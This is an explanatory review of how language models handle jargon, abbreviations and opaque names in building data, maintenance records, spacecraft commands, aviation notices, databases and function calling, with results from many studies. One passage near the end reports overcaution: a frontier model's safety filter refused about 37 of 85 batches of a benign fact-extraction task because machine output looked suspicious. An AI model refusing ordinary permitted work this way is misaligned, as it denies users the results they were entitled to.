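|---|---|---|
| AHU3 | Air handling unit 3 | The piece of equipment |
| SAT | Supply air temperature | The quantity |
| SP | Setpoint | The value is a target, not a measurement |

The whole name therefore means the target temperature for the air that unit 3 supplies. Even a name this orderly depends on local conventions. Engineers also use SP for static pressure, so AHU3_SP on its own could be a pressure reading.

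In 2022, Waterworth and colleagues decoded names like these by combining abbreviation rules with a small statistical language model. Their program tries every way of splitting a name into parts and finds the possible expansions of each part. It then picks the most likely sequence, based on typical phrases about heating and ventilation. It can expand SAF to "supply air fan" even though the name has no breaks between the words.

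The researchers built the program from 3,000 labelled names in 10 buildings and tested it on air handling units in five others. Accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 93.1%. One of the two sources of error was missing vocabulary, such as MOAD for "minimum outside air damper". These errors were easy to correct because they only required adding the term and regenerating the model.

Large language models can do this job from examples. The latest version of Brick has 936 classes of data point, many of them very similar, so a developer can narrow the choice in two stages. The system first retrieves labelled names that look like the new one, then retrieves the class definitions closest to the model's initial guess.

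Suppose the new name is AHU4_MAT_SP, an invented example. The first search might find AHU3_SAT_SP, labelled as a supply air temperature setpoint, and AHU3_MAT, labelled as a mixed air temperature sensor. From these, the model can work out that MAT means mixed air temperature and SP means setpoint. The second search then retrieves perhaps 20 of the 936 definitions, and the model chooses one of them, which keeps it from making up a class that Brick doesn't have.

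The first stage relies on the consistency of abbreviations within a building, so someone still has to label some names at each new site.

A developer can also run several models on each name, accept the answers they agree on and send the rest to a human reviewer. Requiring all the models to agree catches more errors than requiring any two to agree, but creates more work for the reviewer. Neither rule catches an error that all the models share. If every model reads SP as "setpoint" in a building where it means static pressure, the system will accept the wrong answer.

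Labels also omit some information the software needs. For example, AHU3_SAT_SP doesn't indicate which rooms the unit serves. To find out, engineers currently have to trace connections through dozens of pages of mechanical drawings for every building.

Ma and colleagues tried to predict these connections from the equipment types, the names and the connections already on record. They trained three kinds of model on buildings from one collection, then hid some of the known connections in other buildings and tested whether the models could tell them from false ones. A neural network that learns from the pattern of connections did best overall on unseen buildings from the same collection, but no method worked consistently across buildings from other sources or across types of connection. Someone at each site still has to supply much of this information.

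### An annotated ontology

An ontology can show a model how terms relate to each other, as well as what they mean, while a glossary only defines them. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (Fitch and Kurtz, 2026) builds an ontology for an archive of brain scans at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. The archive covers 80 studies and about 2,000 scanning experiments. Researchers often need to search it but don't know how to write queries.

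Every property in the ontology has a plain name and a comment. The entry for hasHandedness, for instance, lists right, left, ambidextrous and unknown as the permitted values, so a model can search for those words. Developers can also add synonyms to an entry, such as "pseudonym" if researchers use that word for what the ontology calls a subject ID.

The system includes the whole ontology, about 18,000 tokens, in every request. The model then writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching data stored as linked facts.

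For comparison, Fitch and Kurtz used a program to convert the ontology and its data into a SQL database with the same names and comments. They tested eight versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on 21 questions. Each score below is the best from several combinations of settings.

| Model | SPARQL with ontology | SQL with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
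| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed | 21 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

The main result is 100% for the ontology against 57% for SQL, but the advantage is this large only with the 27-billion-parameter models. The two smallest models did slightly better with SQL, so a rich description seems to help only models capable enough to use it.

Removing the written meanings, which were in the comments and labels, lowered the best SPARQL score from 21 to 17 and the best SQL score from 12 to 9. When generic identifiers replaced the readable names, the best SPARQL score was 4. Much of the SPARQL score therefore depended on plain names, so the result supports rewriting as well as supplying meanings at run time.

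The system may still answer some new questions incorrectly, despite its perfect score. Fitch and Kurtz developed the questions, the ontology and the instructions together, and changed the ontology or the instructions when a question failed. They also tried 768 combinations of settings for SPARQL but only 64 for SQL, which gave SPARQL more chances at a high score.

SQL had other disadvantages too. Two of the questions are about the structure of the data, such as which classes and properties exist, and suit a network of facts better than a set of tables. The best SQL model got both wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that a database expert could have designed better tables than the conversion program did. They cite another study in which SQL beat SPARQL 30% to 17% when the models received only terse descriptions of the data.

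The comparison is therefore good evidence for writing meanings down and including them in the request, but weak evidence for replacing a database with an ontology. The team could also choose clear names because it was building the ontology from scratch. An organisation with a large existing database usually can't, and a description of a schema as large as SAP's would be too long to include in every request.

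### Tying repair notes to a verified vocabulary

Plant Memory, the system Raj built for the rice-processing plant's maintenance records, tracks how it reached each interpretation. It first expands abbreviations using a table written for the plant, so "plmbr blck" becomes "plummer block", a type of bearing housing. It then matches the text to an ontology of equipment, parts, faults and causes. It stores each interpretation as a separate fact with a confidence score, the words it came from and a status of proposed, verified or rejected.

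Applied to "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", the rules would give roughly these facts:

| Fact | Reading | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Dryer elevator | 0.85 | The name matches, and "Parb." gives the area |
| Part | Bearing | 0.92 or 0.75 | Higher if the storeroom issued a bearing for the job |
| Fault | Bearing wear | 0.55 | The usual fault for a bearing, since the note gives none |
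| Cause | (blank) | – | The system never infers a cause from the short description |

Technicians review the proposed facts, starting with the least certain. AI assistants can search the same collection, with instructions to cite the work orders behind an answer and to say when a fact is unverified. The assistants can submit a technician's answer as a proposed fact but can't change a verified one.

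Raj tested the system on 400 artificial work orders because the plant's own records were confidential. In a simulated review, the system counted facts from structured fields as verified. It then named the correct main cause of a repeated fault in 23 of 28 cases, while the most common entry in the original cause column was correct in 15. For individual faults, it found a cause in 62% of cases, all correctly, and left the rest blank, as a technician would want if the record contained no evidence.

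These results are probably too optimistic. Raj wrote the abbreviation table alongside the program that generated the work orders, so the table covered far more of the shorthand than it would in a real plant.

Fixed rules also did better than a language model in this test. The rules identified 89% of the faults correctly, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on its low reasoning setting, identified 55%. The rules benefited from a matching vocabulary, and a stronger model might well do better. In the final design, the language model fills some gaps and provides a second reading. If its answer differs from a rule's, the rule's answer is kept but moves up the review queue.

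### Where lookups fail

A better dictionary wouldn't prevent one of the language model's mistakes. In the real records behind the test, staff sometimes labelled replacing worn parts as "Preventive", and the artificial work orders copied this habit. The model took the label literally and classed genuine faults as planned maintenance. When Raj let the model override the rules, 99 faults disappeared from the records, and the share of correct diagnoses fell from 82% to 75%.

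"Preventive" is an ordinary word, so a system that looks up only unfamiliar terms would never check it. The site could add a warning about the label to every request, but only after someone notices the habit.

A program can look up every word of the question in a dictionary of jargon instead of relying on the model to pick out the terms. An and colleagues decided against this because it misses misspellings and terms that nobody has added yet. But the two methods miss different things, so there's a good case for using both.

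Terms with several local meanings are harder. Golden-Retriever chooses one subject area for the whole question, which works if every term belongs to the same field. In an invented note such as "Pt seen by PT, PT 14 s", the patient saw a physical therapist and had a prothrombin time of 14 seconds. All three meanings are medical and a dictionary would list them, but only the surrounding words show which one applies each time.

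Glossaries also go out of date. Golden-Retriever can report a missing term, but an outdated entry looks the same as a current one. Suppose a plant replaces pump P-12 with a smaller pump and reuses the number. Until someone updates the entry, the system will keep supplying the old pump's pressure limit, and the model is likely to use it.

None of these studies measured how quickly a glossary becomes unreliable in practice. Raj came closest by adding a new kind of fault to the artificial records. From the tenth month, a conveyor leaked gearbox oil because of a blocked air vent, and the vocabulary had no term for the fault or its cause. The system flagged all seven cases as possible new terms for an engineer to approve, match to an existing term or reject. This result is encouraging for new terms, but the test didn't include an old term whose meaning had changed. The system also can't yet reverse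 a change to its vocabulary, so a wrong approval could be awkward to undo.

Fitch and Kurtz found that changes to their ontology became less frequent but did not stop. Their users were researchers who wanted to search the archive, so the people who benefited from the ontology could also point out what it lacked.

At a plant, much of the checking falls to technicians, who may never use the assistant. Raj calls their willingness to do this work the main operational risk and has not yet tested it. The existing records are discouraging because the fields for symptoms, causes and repairs are mostly empty. To limit the burden, Plant Memory asks about a cause only when the same fault has recurred on the same machine and most of the cases have no reliable explanation.

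## The case that more capable models close the gap

Training models, rewriting names and maintaining glossaries all take continuing work. The fourth view is that much of this work makes up for the weaknesses of small and old models. A capable model needs only a few examples to learn a rare term, and it can use the rest of a command to work out a term it has hardly seen. Proponents of this view expect the gap between plain and clipped wording to shrink with each generation of models until it no longer matters.

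Some earlier results suggest that more capable models close the gap. The largest of the early LLaMA models could interpret far more clinical jargon than the smallest, though both were apparently trained on the same text. Even a very capable model would need to be told that FZ meant "Formal Zone" at one company. The claim is that once a strong model has such facts, terse phrasing should hurt its performance little or not at all. In October 2026, the OrbitTAMP study tested this claim by giving models spacecraft commands in an unfamiliar radio style.

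### From a command to a mission plan

OrbitTAMP's language model turns an operator's command into a partial mission specification, leaving blank whatever the operator didn't state. The specification has entries for priorities, hard limits and total flight time, and for each phase's behaviour, duration and end point. Behaviours come from a numbered list of 13, and each one starts and ends in particular regions around the target spacecraft.

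Takubo and colleagues trace one command through the system. The spacecraft starts about 156 metres behind the target. The operator wants it to drift towards the target, spend one orbit crossing the region nearby, and then withdraw to a point ahead of the target, in the direction called +V-bar. Saving fuel matters more than observation quality, and the operation must take no more than five orbits. The three phases become the behaviour codes [2, 1, 7]:

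| Words in the command | Code | Behaviour | Duration in the specification | Duration after planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drift towards the target" | 2 | Slow, short drift in the +V direction | (blank) | 2.5 orbits |
| "traverse the near-target region for 1 orbit" | 1 | Station-keeping | 1 orbit | 1 orbit |
| "withdraw toward +V-bar" | 7 | Retreat to +V-bar | (blank) | 1.5 orbits |

The right code for "Drift towards the target" depends on where the spacecraft is. If it had started the same distance ahead of the target, the command would have meant behaviour 3, a drift in the opposite direction. The prompt therefore includes the starting region, along with the list of behaviours. Without that list, few readers would guess that crossing a region counts as station-keeping.

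Planning software then fills in the missing values. The middle phase was fixed at one orbit and the total was limited to five, so the permitted durations left only two choices. The planner chose the slower one, which suits an order that prioritizes fuel.

### Four styles of command

The templates produced natural and concise styles as well as the formal and radio ones. The table shows how the order to circle the target begins in each style.

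| Style | Opening words | Length of the whole command |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Circumnavigate the target through the near-target operating region." | 16 words |
| Natural | "Move the chaser around the target along a circumnavigation path." | 18 words |
| Concise | "Chaser task: target circumnavigation." | 11 words |
| Radio | "Circumnavigate target, near-field." | 11 words |

The researchers developed their prompt on 100 commands in the formal, natural and concise styles, then tested it unchanged on two sets of 100 new missions. One set used the same styles, and the other used the radio style, which they had excluded from development.

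At least in this example, the concise style is as short as the radio style and leaves out as much grammar. So the experiment compares an unfamiliar terse style with a familiar mixture that was already partly terse. A comparison with full sentences alone might have shown a larger effect.

### Frontier model, small models and rules

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI and two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral3-8B. They also wrote a conventional program with a fixed list of manoeuvre words, rules for the order of clauses, and patterns for numbers and priorities. The table gives the exact-match scores.

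| System | Familiar styles | Radio style | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78% | 70% | −8 points |
| Ministral3-8B | 70% | 71% | +1 point |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 57% | −35 points |

The rules beat both small models on the familiar styles and lost to both on the radio style. With 100 commands in each set, the rules' 35-point drop is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's 8-point drop could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 6 points. Ministral's score hardly changed.

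GPT-5.6 Terra made only two mistakes in each set. A true drop of up to about four points could still have gone unnoticed, but the result is what the fourth view predicts. It also didn't take the best model available. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Terra as a cheaper "balanced model for everyday work", with Sol as the flagship. (The researchers did run Terra at a high reasoning setting.)

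On the radio commands, Qwen's field-level precision stayed at about 91%, but its recall fell from 90% to 83%. The fields it filled in were right about as often as before, but it missed more of what the operator had asked for.

OrbitTAMP treats such blanks as choices the operator left open, and the planner fills them in without asking. If the model misses an instruction to withdraw ahead of the target, the planner may choose a safe path that ends behind it.

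With the hand-written rules, the full system produced a path for 85 of the 100 radio commands, but only 60 met the operator's intent. In about 25 cases, the spacecraft could have flown a path that nobody had ordered. The development commands led to only about five such cases with the rules and three with Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen failed more often than the rules on those commands, but nearly all its failures produced no path, which an operator would notice.

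### The same model without the schema

GPT-5.6 Terra's 98% depended heavily on the prompt, which contained the mission schema (the blank form) and an ontology of behaviours and regions. Takubo and colleagues also ran the model without either, giving it the command and the physical situation and asking it to propose durations and positions as numbers. The resulting paths rarely matched the operator's intent in any of the three sets of commands.

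A 3,000-token limit on the model's output explains part of this failure. The model reached the limit without answering 45 of the development commands, 44 of the new commands in familiar styles and 69 of the radio commands. It still answered between 31 and 56 commands in each set, but few of those answers can have been right.

The rise from 44 to 69 is too large to be chance, and it is the study's only sign that the frontier model had trouble with radio wording. The two sets describe different missions, so the wording may not fully explain the rise. Still, a model with no list of regions has to work out what "near-field" refers to, which could take many tokens.

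The task in this run was also harder, because the model had to write orbital positions instead of picking codes from a list. In another version, the model had the schema and the ontology but still had to produce the whole plan in one step, including the numbers. It matched the operator's intent far more often, so most of the failure probably came from the missing definitions.

People who favour supplying meanings at run time can therefore cite the 98% as support. The frontier model handled the radio style when it was given the meanings of the terms, and the study doesn't show that it could have done so without them.

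### Letting a small model correct its mistakes

In verifier-guided revision, an ordinary program checks that the model's specification contains all the fields, that every behaviour is on the list and that the time limits are consistent. It then returns any errors to the model, along with the model's previous answer.

It also checks a few kinds of movement against the command. Suppose an operator orders the spacecraft to go from the region ahead of the target, through the region around it, to the region behind. The first end point should be the region around the target, because the spacecraft is already in the region ahead. If the model lists the starting region as its first end point, the program reports the error and the model tries again.

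Qwen3.5-9B's exact-match score on the development commands rose from 75% to 88% when it was allowed up to two revisions. Allowing five didn't raise the score further, because most of the remaining errors were valid specifications with the wrong meaning, which the checks would pass. For example, a specification might put observation quality ahead of fuel when the operator had asked for the reverse.

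Generating more answers helped much less. When Qwen wrote three specifications and then chose one, it scored 76% without revision and 87% with it. Larger sets of answers more often included the correct one, but the model didn't reliably pick it.

Revision brought a small model more than halfway to GPT-5.6 Terra's score without any retraining, but the researchers tried it only on the commands they had used to develop the prompt, not on the radio style. The movement checks depend on recognising particular expressions in the command, so an unfamiliar style could weaken them, as it weakened the hand-written rules.

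### Real notices are harder

OrbitTAMP's label-first commands were tidier than real orders. All of them described missions the system supports, used terms the prompt explained, and involved the same kind of spacecraft operation.

A NOTAM (Notice to Airmen) warns pilots about problems such as closed runways and broken lights, in phrases like "RWY 17L/35R CLSD". In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 real NOTAMs from around the world and had flight dispatchers record what each one meant. They gave all the language models the same instructions and airport reference data.

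| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4% |
| NOTAM-Evolve (a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task) | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% |

The large general models did much better than the small ones, as the fourth view predicts. But DeepSeek-R1 got about one notice in six wrong, even with the reference data. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Some of the errors may also have more to do with local conventions than with language. For example, under the instructions for runway notices, a partial closure counts as a full one.

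The hand-written patterns scored 42.5% on these notices, while OrbitTAMP's rules scored 92% on its familiar styles. The tasks differ, but the wide gap suggests that commands written from templates are much easier to read than real ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's 98% is therefore probably close to the best case.

Training still helped, too. The specialised model nearly matched GPT-4o overall, and on runway notices it scored 83.6%, ahead of both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

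### Shortened text and missing knowledge

*Telegraph English* (2026) describes a method of rewriting text in a compact telegraphic form, at about half the original length. In its tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions about the main facts fell by only 0.9 points, while two smaller models lost 3.0 and 3.4. On harder questions about fine details, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini lost 9.5. These are older models, but the pattern fits the view that more capable models have less trouble with terse text.

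The other study, *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), found the effect in newer models too. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on general questions about mathematics, science and everyday facts, after a program had deleted articles, prepositions, conjunctions and words such as "can". Even this mild shortening lowered accuracy, and it made most of the commercial models write longer answers. GPT-5.4's answers grew by 18 tokens on average, which raised the cost of each question by 15% even though the questions were shorter.

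The two methods shorten text differently. Deleting every preposition turns "Pump water from tank 2 to tank 1" into "Pump water tank 2 tank 1", and the reader can no longer tell which tank to empty. An engineer writing to a colleague would probably keep that information. Some of the loss that Adeyemi and colleagues measured must therefore come from missing information, which no model could restore with certainty.

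Strong models can also lack specialist knowledge even when the wording is clear. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and airport ground operations. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%. The top score had been about 75% in early 2025, so progress was slow. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, though that figure comes from a small quiz at a conference.

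Models failed most often on US regulations, with an average failure rate of 53%, compared with 23% for ground operations. Some of these failures came from mistakes in the answer key. Brooker and Hughes corrected two answers in the key after almost every model had answered differently, and they marked a few more for review. The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one, and an airline could narrow it further by giving the model the regulations.

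*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of longer professional tasks, points to the same weakness. About three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and the paper attributes these failures mainly to a lack of domain knowledge.

### Why small models still matter

Even if the largest models read operational language well, many systems can't use them. Liu and colleagues note that security, cost and operating rules often keep aviation organisations from sending data to an outside company's model. A plant or a ship may also have to keep working when its connection fails.

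Spacecraft are the hardest case. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* explains that a computer in a vacuum has no air to cool it, so heat as well as power limits how much computing it can do. Radiation can corrupt its results, and protecting against this takes more power. A reply from a large model on Earth may arrive too late, or not at all during a communications blackout.

Some commands don't need an immediate answer, however. NASA has used Claude on Earth to help plan drives for its Perseverance rover, and engineers can check a plan in simulation before sending it to Mars. A frontier model could interpret rendezvous commands in the same way. Small models are needed for decisions that can't wait, and Takubo and colleagues chose theirs partly for this reason. Each took up about 10 gigabytes of memory, but the tests ran on a desktop graphics card, so they don't show that either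 model would run on a spacecraft's computer.

Small models can be sensitive to phrasing in ways that an exact-match score on valid commands doesn't reveal. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small models on turning operators' requests into service-level objectives, which are measurable targets such as a maximum response time. The test included invalid requests that the models should have rejected, and three rewordings of each of its 716 requests. Rewording lowered the rejection rate for invalid requests in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 18.8 points.

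The original requests were the short ones, so brevity wasn't the problem here. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the losses. Most models then lost no more than 2.5 points on valid requests, but their rejection rates still fell by 4 to 11 points. OrbitTAMP's test commands all described supported missions, so its results don't show how often a small model would accept an order it should refuse.

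The form of the answer also matters. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) began with a café's ordering system, in which a misread order goes through if it looks valid. In all ten comparisons, small models that wrote their answers in plain words did better than models that used symbols of the same length. The behaviour codes in OrbitTAMP are similarly opaque. A small model might make fewer mistakes if it could write "retreat to +V-bar" instead of 7, and a program could easily convert the phrase back to the code.

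Even so, a small model that manages short commands may struggle with longer jobs. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B completed 42.0% of one set of command-line tasks but only 21.6% of a harder set. Choosing three behaviours from a list of 13 is a narrow task, so the model's scores on it are weak evidence of how it would handle a full shift of orders.

A larger model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its reading ability. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model and a frontier model extracted facts from text full of machine output. The frontier model's safety filter flagged the text as suspicious and refused about 37 of 85 batches. Over three runs, the small model scored 100% and the frontier model 67%, even after the researchers added workarounds for the refusals. Three runs are too few to rank the two models, but an operator with unusual-looking logs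 would have to test for refusals as well as misreadings.

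## Do names matter when a description is supplied?

People who favour rewriting would show the model water_temperature instead of WtTp, while those who favour supplying meanings at run time would keep WtTp and add a line of explanation. Renaming is unnecessary if the explanation makes up for the bad name. Otherwise, an organisation needs better names as well as better documentation.

The database and ontology studies in earlier sections don't show whether names matter when a description is supplied. SNAILS and EGREFINE tested better names but not better descriptions. When Fitch and Kurtz replaced readable names with generic identifiers, the best score fell sharply, but the change also removed the written comments. A fair test keeps the description and changes only the name. Researchers have now run several such tests, mostly on function calling.

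### How a model calls a function

In function calling, a developer gives the model a list of functions, and the model replies with a structured request that ordinary software carries out. A function might search a database or change a setting on a machine. Each function's definition contains a name, a description of what it does, and its parameters, which are the inputs it needs. Each parameter has a name, a description, and often a list of permitted values. The model reads all of this as text, together with the user's request.

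Suppose an operator types "AHU-01 supply air to 13". The table shows two invented definitions of the same function.

| Part of the definition | Natural names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Function | set_target_temperature | fn_12 |
| Parameter | air_stream | p2 |
| Description of the parameter | Which air the target applies to | Which air the target applies to |
| Permitted values | supply, return, room | v1, v2, v3 |
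| Descriptions of the values | Air sent to the rooms; air drawn back from the rooms; air in the rooms | Air sent to the rooms; air drawn back from the rooms; air in the rooms |
| Correct call | set_target_temperature(unit="AHU-01", air_stream="supply", celsius=13) | fn_12(p1="AHU-01", p2="v1", p3=13) |

Both calls do the same thing. With natural names, the model would probably choose "supply" even without the descriptions. With codes, it has to connect "supply air" to "air sent to the rooms" and then to v1, and copy the code correctly.

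### Valid answers can still be wrong

Developers can guarantee that the model's answer is on the list. As the model writes, a filter removes every token that would lead to a value outside the list and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p(v) is the probability the model gave to a permitted value v, the filtered probability is roughly:

p_filtered(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w)

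where the sum runs over all the permitted values w. (Real filters work one token at a time, so the exact figures can differ.)

In another invented building, the list includes DAT_SP, the target temperature for discharge air (another term for supply air), and SpT_SP, the target temperature for the space, or room. Without a filter, the model assigns a probability of 60% to supply_air_temp, which isn't on the list, 25% to SpT_SP and 15% to DAT_SP. The filter removes supply_air_temp, which raises SpT_SP to 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%.

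The model's first choice had the right meaning, and the software would have rejected it as invalid. With the filter, the most likely result is a valid order to cool the rooms to 13°C. A filter also forces the model to choose when nothing on the list fits, unless the developer adds an option such as "none of these".

A description of DAT_SP would help, because it would raise that option's probability before the filter acts. But models can choose wrongly even when every option has a description. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about 11 databases into function-calling tasks. One version offers seven general functions, such as filter_data and sort_data, and lists the permitted column names with a short description of each. DeepSeek-V3 did best of the models called directly, but completed only 7% of these tasks. When it chose the right function, it filled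 in 67% of the parameters correctly.

Most of the failures on this version were badly formatted outputs. A filter could prevent those, but it could not correct a wrong column. Elder and colleagues also cite evidence that forcing a model to write in a fixed format can impair its reasoning.

Sometimes the description is incomplete. One question, for example, asks about a footballer on a particular date. The date column stores more than the date, so the model has to cut each entry down to its first ten characters before searching. This isn't clear from the column's name or description, so the model has to look at the data to find out.

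### Training a model to read descriptions

In 2024, models built for function calling could depend heavily on names. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced all the function and parameter names in Seal-Tools, a public test, with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything needed to choose and use a function, but the performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model trained for function calling, dropped significantly.

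The likely reason is that names were reliable clues in training. If a function called fetch_data was always the right choice for a certain kind of request, the model could learn to pick it without reading the description. It would then make mistakes in a system where fetch_data does something else. Parameter names can cause the same problem, since one system might expect "timeout" as a whole number of seconds and another as text such as "10s".

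Lin and colleagues therefore trained their own models, called Hammer, with a method known as function masking:

1. A program replaces the function names in the training examples with random strings.
2. It does the same to the parameter names.
3. It randomises the default values and moves them into the parameter descriptions.
4. It changes the correct answers to use the new strings.

A model can't use a random string to choose a function, so it has to learn from the descriptions. When Lin and colleagues scrambled the names in Seal-Tools, Hammer's performance dropped much less than xLAM's.

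They also applied the method to DeepSeek-Coder, the model family xLAM was built on. Across five sets of tests, the version trained with masking had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.9, against 67.7 for xLAM-7B-fc. The score rose from 76.9 to 93.2 on Seal-Tools but fell by four to six points on both parts of another test, API-Bank. Masking may not explain all the difference, because the new training data also included 7,500 requests that none of the available functions could satisfy.

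In a separate experiment, masking a larger share of the examples slowed learning on the task the model was being trained for but improved its results on a different one. A plant that will only ever use one fixed set of names may not want slower learning in exchange for better results on other tasks.

### Renamed functions on newer models

More recent models depend less on names when a description is supplied, at least for simple requests. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, ran two small models on 2,501 requests from a public function-calling test. They replaced the function and parameter names with neutral identifiers such as function_01 and arg_01 but kept the descriptions. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-4B.

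*Live API-Bench* suggests that a description has to be specific to make up for an uninformative name. Elder and colleagues replaced the function and parameter names with FUNC_0, ARG_1 and so on, then tested agents that could see the result of each call before making the next. In one version of the tasks, each function does a very specific job, with a description such as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", and removing the names lowered the completion rate by only about 3%. In the two versions with more general functions, the completion rate fell to nearly zero.

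Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions. A description of a general sorting function is accurate, but it doesn't show that the function is the third step in answering a question about schools. The tasks in those two versions also need nearly three calls on average, so small losses at each step multiply. With the original names, the agents had completed only 5% to 17% of these tasks, so the collapse was a fall of at most 17 percentage points.

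Names seem to have little influence on which function a current model picks when several could do the job. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models, varying one part of the function definition at a time. The function's name had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates. In one task where the options differed only in their names, all the models except Gemini chose the first one listed in 79% to 96% of trials.

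Descriptions can have much larger effects, for better or worse. Fitch and Kurtz cite a study in which adding descriptions improved accuracy by more than 20% on database columns with uninformative names. But *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which small edits to a description greatly changed which function a model tended to select. An organisation that relies on descriptions therefore has to keep them accurate, and a November 2026 study measured the effects of failing to do so.

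### Thirty databases with opaque names

In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about databases through a semantic layer. A semantic layer is a list of plain business terms, with descriptions, that someone has matched to the database's tables and columns. The agent reads the business terms first, but it needs the real column names to write its final query.

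The researchers copied 30 databases and replaced every table and column name with a code such as t_8e107 or c_06e4c. They left the data and the business terms alone. The agent then had one of four ways to find the real names:

- A lookup gave the table and column behind each business term the agent asked about.
- A fuller listing gave the name, type and description of every column in the tables it asked about.
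- A translator turned a structured request into a database query, from which the agent could read the names.
- With no tool, the agent had to guess the names from the business terms and their descriptions.

The renamed databases had two versions. In the outdated version, 213 of the 2,312 descriptions still mentioned old names, which were replaced with the new codes in the corrected version. The table shows the share of 135 questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

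| Model | Database names | Lookup | Fuller listing | Translator | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 88.4% | 86.4% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| | Codes, outdated descriptions | 84.4% | 84.0% | 69.1% | 0% |
| | Codes, corrected descriptions | 87.4% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Original | 64.2% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 51.6% |
| | Codes, outdated descriptions | 37.5% | 45.7% | 35.8% | 0% |
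| | Codes, corrected descriptions | 60.7% | 57.5% | 47.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 20.7% | 26.9% | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| | Codes, outdated descriptions | 10.9% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 0% |
| | Codes, corrected descriptions | 17.8% | 20.5% | 10.4% | 6.2% |

With the lookup and corrected descriptions, opaque names lowered Gemini's score by only one point. This drop is well within the noise, since about a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong across any two runs of the agent with the translator. The Qwen models lost about three points each. These results are the best evidence that an organisation can leave bad names in place if it supplies their meanings.

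However, the business terms still gave the agent plain names to work with. Someone had to write those terms and match each one to a column, which is much the same work as creating the natural views that Luoma and Kumar recommend. In practice, the two remedies may differ mainly in where the plain names are stored.

Without a tool, no model could guess the codes. The few successes with corrected descriptions came when sample queries in those descriptions happened to contain the new names. On the 24 questions that offered no such hint, every model failed all 72 attempts.

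The outdated descriptions did surprising damage. Only 9% of the descriptions mentioned old names, yet with the lookup Qwen3.5-27B scored 23 points lower than it did with corrected descriptions. Gemini lost only three points with the lookup but about ten with the translator. Roughly half of Gemini's loss with the translator, compared with the original databases, came from queries that used old names copied from the descriptions. (The comparison may slightly understate the damage, because the program that corrected the descriptions also garbled some ordinary words that matched old table names.)

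These mistakes were at least easy to detect. The old names no longer existed, so a query that used one would fail. An outdated description that pointed to a different existing column would be harder to catch.

### Renaming variables in code

Programs offer another way to test names, because a programmer can rename everything in a program without changing what it does. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to work out what programs would output, using the original names and four kinds of replacement:

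- Placeholders show only the type of item, as in class1 or var2.
- Look-alike names are strings of nearly identical characters that differ mainly in length.
- Names from another field have nothing to do with the program, such as adrenaline_fd.
- Misleading names suggest the wrong behaviour, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers.

The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. ClassEval contains longer programs with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming puzzles.

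| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
| Placeholders | 81% | 83% |
| Look-alike | 76% | 76% |
| Another field | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading | 81% | 87% |

Look-alike names did the most harm in six of the eight combinations of model and test. Misleading names did the most harm in only one, and on the puzzles they did the least harm of the four. The ClassEval figures come from only 37 programs, so differences of a few points there mean little, but the harm from look-alike names is consistent.

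This is probably because misleading names are still easy to tell apart. A model that follows the program line by line can ignore the meaning of compute_max, but it still has to track which variable is which. Operators should expect the same difficulty with long lists of similar codes. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report that the most common function-calling failures are wrong functions and wrong parameters, especially when functions have similar names. If an organisation must use codes, it should at least choose ones that differ by more than a character or two.

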